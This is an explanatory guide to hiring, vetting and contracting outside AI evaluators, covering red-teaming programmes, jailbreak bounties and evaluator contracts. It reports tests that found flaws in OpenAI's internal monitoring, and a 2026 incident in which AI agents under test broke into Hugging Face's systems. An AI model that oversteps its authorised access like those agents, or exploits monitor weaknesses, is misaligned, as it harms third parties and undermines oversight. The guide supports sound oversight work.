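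The outside evaluators made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them highly urgent. OpenAI acted on nine of those 12 and on two of the other ten. Some changes affected the experiment itself. OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, tried a stronger harness and switched to the latest version of a virology test. It also added a new troubleshooting test, apparently TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the model could not have seen. Other changes only made the report clearer, such as explaining how OpenAI had calculated the experts' scores and counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

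OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted it to apply a technique to every test in which the system generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- They wanted ProtocolQA removed from the threshold decision, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.
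- They asked how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI said closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions anyway, so the comparison would show little.

It did not describe the eight less urgent recommendations that it left aside.

The disagreement over ProtocolQA mattered because the retrained model's weakness at laboratory troubleshooting was part of the case for placing it below High. TroubleshootingBench makes OpenAI's decision easier to defend, since every model fell short of the experts' 36.4% there too.

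The reviewers could not determine whether better training would have produced a more dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues listed reasons it might have, including their small datasets and simple tools. The Forum says such reviews are most valuable early, while staff can still change the design. But OpenAI's reviewers started from a draft paper, when much of the expensive work was presumably already done.

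SecureBio also tested the retrained model, which on average performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open rival at the time. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI's staff had to make those comparisons themselves. Even a well-chosen outside job can create more work for staff late in the release window.

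### Biology panels at OpenAI and Anthropic

For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. The experts tried potentially dangerous biological tasks with it and filled in a survey. They rated its success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. It did about as well as a specialist on knowledge questions, but worse on tasks that required using tools, possibly because of technical glitches.

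The 7.7 measures how well the model did the tasks, not how much it would help a novice. OpenAI published the experts' views on that in words, without a number. The experts expected the largest benefit for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Someone with undergraduate biology would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

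OpenAI later wrote that a panel had done the same kind of exercise for GPT-5, and that the system cards for both launches covered it. However, the GPT-5 card's sections on red teaming and biological risk give no panel size or score for the exercise, so outsiders can't compare the two. They describe a search for jailbreaks by 19 people with biology PhDs, who reported 46 in about 380 hours of work. OpenAI judged that three of these, or one for about every 127 hours, contained information of practical use for a weapon. Its monitor would have blocked all three.

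OpenAI treated both models as High as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A few experts' predictions about novices could hardly have provided that evidence. A more direct test is to give novices the model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent with people who had no background in biology. On a quiz about one dangerous biological agent, they averaged 50.5% with the product and 44.7% without it. On a second quiz, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. The groups had between 33 and 48 people, and OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect. The safeguards were also on, so the quiz results can't be used to check what the seven experts saw in the helpful-only version.

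*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains. Novices with language models outperformed those with only the internet, and on some tasks they outperformed experts. The tasks were done on a computer, though, and OpenAI's experts had thought novices would struggle in the laboratory.

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview using both an expert panel and two trials of how much the model helped participants. According to an online summary of the system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, the experts' median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, and none gave the highest rating. In the trial on virology procedures, participants who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6. Another page of the summary, *Section 2*, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control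 group and 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent. The trial is the stronger evidence because it compared what people produced with and without the model. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on two experts.

A small panel becomes a bigger problem as models approach a threshold. In June, Anthropic said its judgement about Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models. When it later used a similar panel for Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objected that most of the risk decision rested on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. It also objected that Anthropic had not asked any third party to verify its claims about the CB-2 threshold. The experts had supplied ratings but had not checked the conclusion Anthropic drew from them.

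### Extra hours or extra expertise

Outside evaluators can add specialist expertise as well as hours. The Forum calls this expertise the most common form of supplementation but gives no figures. The GPT-5 card reports that more than 400 outside testers did over 5,000 hours of red teaming, more than four times what the hypothetical ten-person team could supply in its four-week window.

The 400 testers averaged only about 12 hours each. If each had needed ten hours of staff training, as the contractors in the earlier example did, OpenAI would have used 4,000 hours of staff time to get 5,000 hours of testing. Red teaming works on this scale because a tester can start with a chat window and a page of instructions, but the same 400 people could not have rerun OpenAI's internal tests.

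Many of them also knew things the staff may not have known. OpenAI's campaign on violent attacks used 25 people from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. For an earlier model, GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 red teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Few in-house teams could cover that many languages, though the Forum probably doesn't have languages in mind when it writes about specialist expertise.

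The seven experts who probed ChatGPT Agent worked at most 35 hours in total, less than 3% of the invented team's capacity. That is too little help to justify hiring such a panel just to relieve a busy team.

Attacks on safeguards probably account for most of the outside evaluators' hours, but most of the separate engagements in the system cards depend on expertise. Automation is likely to make expertise even more important. Microsoft's red team used software to help run almost a million adversarial conversations with GPT-5, far more than people could have typed. The system cards may exaggerate the experts' share, however, because a developer is more likely to mention a panel of virologists than contractors who reran a test or read transcripts.

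## Finding and vetting evaluators

After deciding which jobs to send out, a manager has to find evaluators who can do the work and be trusted with the company's model. How much vetting the evaluators need depends on what they will see and use.

OpenAI's public programmes range from an open contest to a bounty limited to vetted testers. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes the open contest, which the company ran in August 2025 with $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in gpt-oss. Anyone could already download that model's weights, so letting strangers attack it added little risk. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty programme for safety problems in its products (OpenAI, 2026). It was more careful with biology. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5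 to answer all five of its biosafety questions, but only people invited from a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and approved applicants could take part, presumably because a working prompt would be dangerous if it leaked.

### Six checks, in order

People who will use a helpful-only model or see secret test questions need more thorough vetting. It makes sense to check skill first, because there is no point in investigating the trustworthiness of someone who can't do the work.

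| Check | For an individual | For a firm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subject knowledge | Degrees, publications, work history | The same, for each person who will do the work | Experts who have never tested a model |
| 2. Trial task with known answers | Suits almost everyone | Staff assigned to the job should take it, not the firm's best people | Whether they can find problems nobody knows about yet |
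| 3. Identity and background | The developer checks directly | The developer checks the company and its owners; the firm checks its staff | People with no record, and subcontractors |
| 4. Security of their systems | Often unnecessary if the developer lends equipment | Essential if the firm stores results or runs tests itself | A safe office network with an unsafe test environment |
| 5. Other clients | Employer, consulting work, shares | All AI clients and investors | Anything the evaluator leaves out, and later changes |
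| 6. Clearance for classified material | Needs a government sponsor | May also need approval for its premises | Whether they have any skill at testing |

Firms vary so much that their names reveal little about their skills. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes some that run technical tests, some that supply experts such as doctors or insurance adjusters, and some that sell software clients can use to run their own tests. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* explains that the company uses only named experts with public reputations because they have more to lose by giving in to pressure. That may work for senior academics, but it would exclude younger specialists and people from defence work who have never been able to publish.

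A trial task is especially useful for jobs like reading transcripts. Suppose staff have already judged 40 transcripts and found that 10 break the company's policy. A candidate flags 10 transcripts, gets 7 of them right and misses 3 real violations. The candidate agrees with staff on 34 of the 40, or 85%. This sounds good, but someone who flagged nothing would agree with them on 30, or 75%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

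kappa = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which the two agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags a transcript. Both flagged a quarter of the transcripts, so c = 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 and kappa is 0.6. Someone would score 1 by matching the staff exactly and 0 by flagging nothing.

The trial is still too small to rank good candidates, so it can only weed out the worst. Someone who catches 7 out of 10 violations could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 89% (95% confidence interval).

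In a trial, red teamers could attack an old model whose weaknesses the staff already know, and test-builders could look for errors that staff have planted in a set of tasks. In some specialist fields the staff don't know the answers, so they have to borrow problems from someone who has real results, such as Dyno with its unpublished RNA sequences. Candidates may also get an AI model to do the trial for them, so it is safer to watch them work.

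Background checks are a defence against malicious evaluators, such as one Charnock and colleagues imagine using a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to an unreleased model's weights or the systems that control them. A biologist who only types questions into a helpful-only model seems to fall outside that rule, but a developer should probably check that person anyway because the answers could be dangerous.

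Evaluators' declarations of their other clients go out of date quickly, so the developer should ask for new ones before each release. Classified tests require security clearance, which can take months and which companies can't grant themselves. Most developers will find it easier to leave these tests to a government institute.

### What published standards cover

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

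*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. The evaluator must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can examine its internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must control what it tests, how it tests and how it presents the results, and it must be open about its methods.

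The developer has to provide most of what AEF-1 requires. A manager who knows that a firm follows AEF-1 knows how the firm works and what it expects from the developer, but not whether it is competent in biology or hacking.

SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, discloses which versions of a model it tested and whether anyone funded the work, and says so if its access was too limited. It also has some extra rules worth asking other firms about. It never shares certain tasks with anyone, and it compares scores on these with scores on its other tasks. A model that does much better on the others may have seen them in training. SecureBio also adds unique pieces of text, called canary strings, to its tests to make leaked copies easier to find. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks.

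The EU Code is more specific about qualifications. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. The Code lists three kinds of evidence, any one of which may be enough:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is either published and peer-reviewed or widely used
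- three years of work in the field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Outside evaluators must also have experience evaluating models, suitable information security and, if they need confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The experience requirement matters because a virologist with a PhD could meet the first criterion without having tested a model.

The Code requires outside evaluation unless the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). One such effort is a public call open for 20 business days. Those four weeks would take up the invented team's whole release window, so the search has to start earlier. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

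The European AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the response as positive, with some questions and concerns, and warns that the office's views may change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the British and American governments, has published best practice for third-party evaluators, but the guidance covers only automated tests.

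Several accreditation schemes also started in 2026, but they are of limited use for choosing a frontier model evaluator. CREST, a non-profit that represents the cybersecurity industry, launched one in July and has accredited ten firms, according to Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited*. The scheme covers how firms use AI in their own penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems), not whether they can test an AI model. CREST's second scheme, released in August, is more relevant because it covers security testing of AI, but it would not show whether a firm knows biology. The British Standards Institution's three new schemes assess AI products, not evaluators, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

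In September, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for organisations employing evaluators and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A registry should make candidates easier to find, but it is too early to know how well a listing will indicate an evaluator's quality.

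### Keeping a standing roster

Vetting evaluators takes too long to leave until a release window. A developer can avoid the rush by keeping a standing roster of evaluators it has already vetted, put under contract and trained.

OpenAI invited applications for such a roster, its Red Teaming Network, in 2023, as an alternative to selecting people separately before each major release. It listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry to child safety, and looked for people with expertise, varied backgrounds and no conflicts of interest. Applicants did not need experience with AI. The company chooses members to suit each project and pays them for their time. Members usually work under non-disclosure agreements, and might work as little as five hours a year.

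Applications to OpenAI's red teaming network closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI said it might reopen them "in the near future", but they were still closed in November 2026. Its announcement doesn't include pay rates, membership numbers or turnover, and it is unclear how much the company still uses the network. The list of biology red teamers it used for GPT-5.5 suggests that it has kept a roster in some form, though its members may not be the people in the original network.

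A roster of evaluators has to be larger than the number needed at any one time. If a team needs seven trained contractors and each person on its roster has a 50% chance of being free, a roster of 14 will supply seven on average but will fall short about two times in five. With a roster of 21, the team will have at least seven about 96% of the time. These figures assume that people's schedules are unrelated. If most of them are academics who are busy during exams, or if they also work for other developers, the roster needs to be larger.

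Training a roster of 21 people takes 210 hours of staff time, at ten hours each. If a fifth of them leave every year, training replacements takes about 42 hours annually. Hiring and training seven new people for each of five releases a year would take 350 hours. The roster takes less staff time even in its first year, unless refresher training and repeat checks use up the difference.

Rosters of general-purpose attackers may become less important than rosters of specialists. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) says that existing approaches to red teaming did not scale and had become a bottleneck, and announces a model trained to find vulnerabilities.

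### When developers share an evaluator

Few organisations can do this work, so AI developers often turn to the same ones. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking support from a handful of small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and November 5. On October 22, it published the results of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

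Developers that share an evaluator are also exposed to the same mistakes. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If three developers use three evaluators whose errors are unrelated, the chance that all three developers miss it is 0.1%. If they use the same evaluator and its test has the same fault each time, the chance is 10%. Each developer's own chance of missing it is 10% in both cases, but a shared fault can affect the whole industry at once, with no conflicting results to reveal it. A fault in a shared test environment can spread in the same way, as in the 2026 incidents involving Irregular.

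Hiring a second evaluator would reduce one developer's chance of missing a problem from 10% to 1%, but only if the two evaluators make unrelated errors. Two firms that use the same questions can easily make the same mistake. A manager should therefore ask where a firm gets its tests as well as who its clients are. SecureBio, for instance, has tested OpenAI's models and helped create the virology test that Anthropic uses.

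Confidentiality is another concern. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies' systems could inadvertently carry knowledge from one company to another, even without sharing documents. They suggest measures used in other industries, including screening personnel, separating duties and giving each person only the information they need. Small evaluators would find these measures harder to adopt. A firm with six specialists would struggle to staff separate teams for two rival developers, and keeping the teams apart would stop them learning from each other.

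METR had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring before one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's. The two found several new vulnerabilities. The earlier work probably helped, and a developer that refused to hire anyone who had worked for a competitor would go without that kind of experience.

Qualified evaluators are so scarce that sharing them is usually better than going without. Developers can limit the risk of sharing by asking for different individuals on sensitive parts of the work and by having a second evaluator run different tests for any result that could decide a release. Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September urging companies to, among other things, give several groups access.

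The pool of potential evaluators may also be larger than it looks. Adan and colleagues studied three international testing exercises run by government institutes. In the 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show it running any models. The researchers also studied 12 African projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but lacked control of computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. Developers could involve more such groups by providing computing power and model access, but the groups would then depend on the companies whose models they were testing.

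## Writing the contract: confidentiality, publication and pay

An outside evaluator may test an unreleased model, read a developer's internal results and find something the developer would rather keep quiet. Before the work starts, the two sides have to agree on what the evaluator may publish, who must approve it and what the developer will pay.

In November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI describes them as illustrative, so the full contracts may contain terms the public can't see. The evaluator is called a "Supplier" in two excerpts and a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in the third, which suggests OpenAI uses at least two templates. Evaluators should check which template they are signing, because the researcher wording gives them more freedom.

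### What counts as confidential

Under the supplier wording, three kinds of information are confidential:

- anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the evaluator learns through the work
- the evaluator's own work product, which would include its notes, scores and reports
- the terms of the agreement

Most confidentiality agreements protect the client's information. Also protecting the work product makes an evaluator's conclusions confidential as soon as the evaluator writes them down, even if they contain no OpenAI secrets. Because the terms are confidential too, an evaluator can't tell readers what restrictions it worked under unless OpenAI agrees or has already made them public.

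A separate definition, "Non-Public Models", covers any models, versions or snapshots that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the date the evaluator wants to publish. Their outputs are confidential, as is any work product the evaluator created using the models.

This definition matters because evaluators often test versions that are never released. OpenAI reported in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Under the published wording, releasing a model would end confidentiality for a launch candidate's outputs if that candidate was the same as the released version, but not for the checkpoints' outputs. A biologist's most worrying transcript will probably come from a helpful-only model, which is not meant for release, so the transcript is likely to stay confidential even after the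 product is released.

The confidentiality duty doesn't cover information that is already public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it received from someone free to share it. The researcher wording also exempts information that the evaluator's staff developed without access to OpenAI's secrets. It allows disclosures that a law or court requires, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

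An evaluator that brings its own tests should list them in an annex to the contract. Otherwise it may have trouble proving that it had them before the work began. Tests it writes during the engagement are probably work product, and therefore confidential.

### Permission to publish

An OpenAI supplier may use its work for non-commercial research, teaching or academic publication if OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. Disclosing confidential information also requires OpenAI's advance written permission. Either the supplier "retains" the right to use the work in these ways or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which implies that OpenAI owns the work under some agreements. A testing firm that wants to reuse a test it created for OpenAI with another client would need broader rights.

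OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit its review to those grounds. The clause also sets no deadline for OpenAI to reply and gives the evaluator no way to appeal, so the evaluator would apparently have to wait even if OpenAI took a year.

Under the researcher wording, a non-commercial publication may include information that OpenAI has approved in writing. It may also include, without approval, results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available.

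Only the researcher wording has a time limit. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses each piece of information, except that trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. If OpenAI gives an evaluator one test score on March 1, 2027 and another on April 1, and neither is a trade secret, confidentiality ends on March 1, 2029 for the first and April 1, 2029 for the second. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks would release about ten more in two years.

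A trade secret is roughly information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods would easily qualify. A score on a hacking test probably wouldn't, though a developer could argue that competitors would learn from it how good its unreleased model was. The excerpts don't name anyone to settle such a dispute.

| What the evaluator wants to publish | Before release | After release | If OpenAI never releases the model |
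|---|---|---|---|
| Any results, under the supplier wording | Needs written approval | Needs written approval | Needs written approval |
| Results from the version meant for release, under the researcher wording | Needs written approval | No approval needed if non-commercial | Needs approval for two years, or longer if a trade secret |
| Results from other versions, under the researcher wording | Needs written approval | Needs approval for two years, or longer if a trade secret | Needs approval for two years, or longer if a trade secret |

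Rules for models that are never released are becoming more important as evaluators study the models that developers use internally. A developer can agree to let evaluators publish findings about these models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a report that METR published in May 2026.

### What the developer pays for

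OpenAI promises in its description of these arrangements that pay will never depend on results, but the contract excerpts contain no payment clause. An evaluator should ask to have the promise written into its own contract. The fee should also not depend on OpenAI approving a publication, since a developer could otherwise delay payment until the evaluator softened its text.

Bounties pay only those who succeed, as with the $25,000 that OpenAI offered for a biosafety jailbreak. This is a sensible way to pay for finding flaws, but not for an assessment that might find none.

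The contract should also specify who pays if the release date moves. If the seven contractors in the earlier example wait two weeks for a model, they lose a total of 490 hours of work, worth $73,500 at $150 an hour. A firm that has turned down other work will want a fee for the delay.

For evaluators that refuse payment, free use of the model can be the most valuable part of the arrangement. The contract should specify how fast they can use it as well as how much, because a large credit is of little use in a two-week evaluation if rate limits let the evaluator spend only a tenth of it.

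### Terms from other developers and evaluators

Other developers' terms are mostly known from short descriptions, not contract wording. The Future of Life Institute recorded that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text. Anthropic also published its own summary of their main findings. This sounds similar to OpenAI's practice, but it is impossible to tell without the contract wording whether Anthropic could refuse permission altogether.

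Evaluators have been more open about how these reviews work. When METR (2025) published its review of the gpt-oss experiments, it noted that its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to review and approve the post. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was missing from the public version of its GPT-5 evaluation: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some background on an interim report. He said none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they know what kind of material is missing.

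SecureBio's published terms let it choose its methods and control the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. This gives them narrower grounds for intervening than OpenAI's supplier wording, which requires approval of the whole text.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to more detailed terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to a commitment it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a removal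 just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo's agreement also has an unusual rule about interviews. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but it makes interviews much less useful as evidence.

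OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz reports that Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public, which makes its terms stricter than Apollo's in that respect. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's control over these choices and to the different terms it set for each organisation. Some differences are reasonable because the organisations do different jobs, but they make the findings harder to compare.

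### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a METR contractor. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms they worked under and gives a detailed timeline.

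METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on July 29, the day the first visit began. Six were close to questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The agreement left out three other topics METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

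OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from July 7 or later. Related events in May and after July 13 were out of scope.

The investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. They could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems and had to ask for it.

| Visit | Data the investigators had | What happened next |
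|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | At first about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message entries; later about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries | They submitted a draft on August 1, noting that they could not draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time and more interviews | They submitted a longer draft on August 7; OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity |
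| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, for a total of about 1,300 | They submitted a new version on August 19 and published the report on August 26 |

The final data set covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board at the centre of the investigation. The investigators had asked for broader data on August 3, but offered to carry on without it if they could describe the gaps in their report. OpenAI accepted this offer because collecting the data would have taken much longer. The investigators then wrote in their second draft that important events might be missing, and OpenAI invited them back to work with a far more complete set. They seem to have received more data because they had the right to publish the limitations of their work.

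The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This ruled out experiments on how the model would behave in other situations, but the investigators did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR and Redwood took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. They valued this use at about $400,000, or roughly $22,000 per investigator per day. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

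OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the work in general language, but it could remove any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on a description of each redaction, to appear in its place in the text. At the top of the report, the investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the investigators would have used this statement to warn readers that something was missing.

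The published report identifies several redactions. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model, and some technical information about the test system. The investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback on other parts of the text.

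The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Readers can't see the effect of such decisions from a redaction statement, because it covers only what the developer removed.

### Objections to the terms, and OpenAI's reply

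*The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation, in an article The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten each night. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation had covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property.

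In OpenAI's defence, it had planned a two-day visit and twice invited the investigators back. A spokesperson said OpenAI had supported the report's publication and would use what it had learned to improve future investigations. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the additional data had greatly strengthened their work, and Cotra said their view of the incident had changed a lot over the six days.

The extra visits address much of the criticism about time and missing data, but not Shlegeris's objection, because OpenAI left the questions and dates unchanged. The investigators also had no right to the extra visits, which depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

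OpenAI's terms for another project that summer were more restrictive. When METR and Redwood tested its internal monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Some secrecy was reasonable, since a full account of the weaknesses might have helped someone exploit them. But OpenAI could have let the evaluators disclose that there were redactions without revealing the weaknesses.

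### Clauses to agree before the work starts

Negotiating these terms during a release window wastes testing time. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that in the week he left the company, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements to access and scope. Between releases, a developer can settle most terms in a standing agreement, then add a short schedule for each model.

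The schedule should define the scope by listing the questions, model versions, dates and records the evaluator will get. The testing period should start when the last of the records arrives, so that late data doesn't use up the evaluator's time. The evaluator should be able to publish a list of what it asked for and did not receive. It also needs access to the evidence until the text is final. Wijk and colleagues, for example, could not fully check some examples they added after leaving OpenAI's offices.

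Review deadlines can be short. The 2026 investigators recorded the dates of four rounds of OpenAI's comments, which took one, five, one and three days. The final report was 91 pages, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Suppose an evaluator receives a model on the third working day of a four-week window before release, tests it for ten working days and writes for three. A five-day review would end on the last day of the window, but a ten-day review would end a week after the release. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator should be free to publish everything except details that could help someone cause serious harm.

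The contract should list the permitted grounds for redaction, such as trade secrets, personal data, unfixed security weaknesses and dangerous technical information. Like Apollo's agreement, it should rule out removing a finding because it is unfavourable. The developer should give a written reason for each redaction, and the two sides should name someone in advance to settle disputes quickly. The developer can correct factual errors, but the evaluator should have the final say on interpretation and tone.

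Evaluators should be able to mark each redaction in the text and explain how it affects their conclusions. They should also be able to publish, without the developer's approval, a statement like the one in the Hugging Face report. A contract with confidential terms needs an exception for this statement and for a description of the scope, access and pay.

Both sides have to report incidents. METR (2026) describes the theft of one of its access keys to an AI company's models. METR noticed a surge in usage unrelated to any evaluation, traced it to a researcher's compromised personal server, cut off the researcher's access, and kept the company informed. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations, including one at the UK institute. A contract could require a first notice within 24 hours, even if the cause is still unknown. Developers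 should also have to tell evaluators about changes to the model under test. If an incident affects another organisation's systems, the evaluator must be free to warn that organisation.

Liability is harder to agree on, because a small non-profit that takes no fee can't pay for the damage if a developer's model attacks another company. One fair division would make the evaluator responsible for its own carelessness, such as leaving a key on an unprotected server, up to a limit that its insurance covers. The developer would pay for harm the model caused while the evaluator was following the agreed safety rules. Both should check that their insurance covers damage by an AI agent, since older policies may not mention it.

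Evaluators also need legal protection for testing in good faith. A developer's terms of use may forbid the attacks it has hired an evaluator to attempt, and computer-misuse laws in the United States and Britain depend on whether a person had authorisation. The contract should therefore list the systems the evaluator may test and the methods it may use. The developer can't authorise attacks on anyone else's systems. It should promise not to sue the evaluator or suspend its accounts for work within those limits, or for an honest mistake that the evaluator reports promptly.

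The developer's employees also need protection. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees reluctant to talk to evaluators. Written guidance on what employees may share would reduce that risk.

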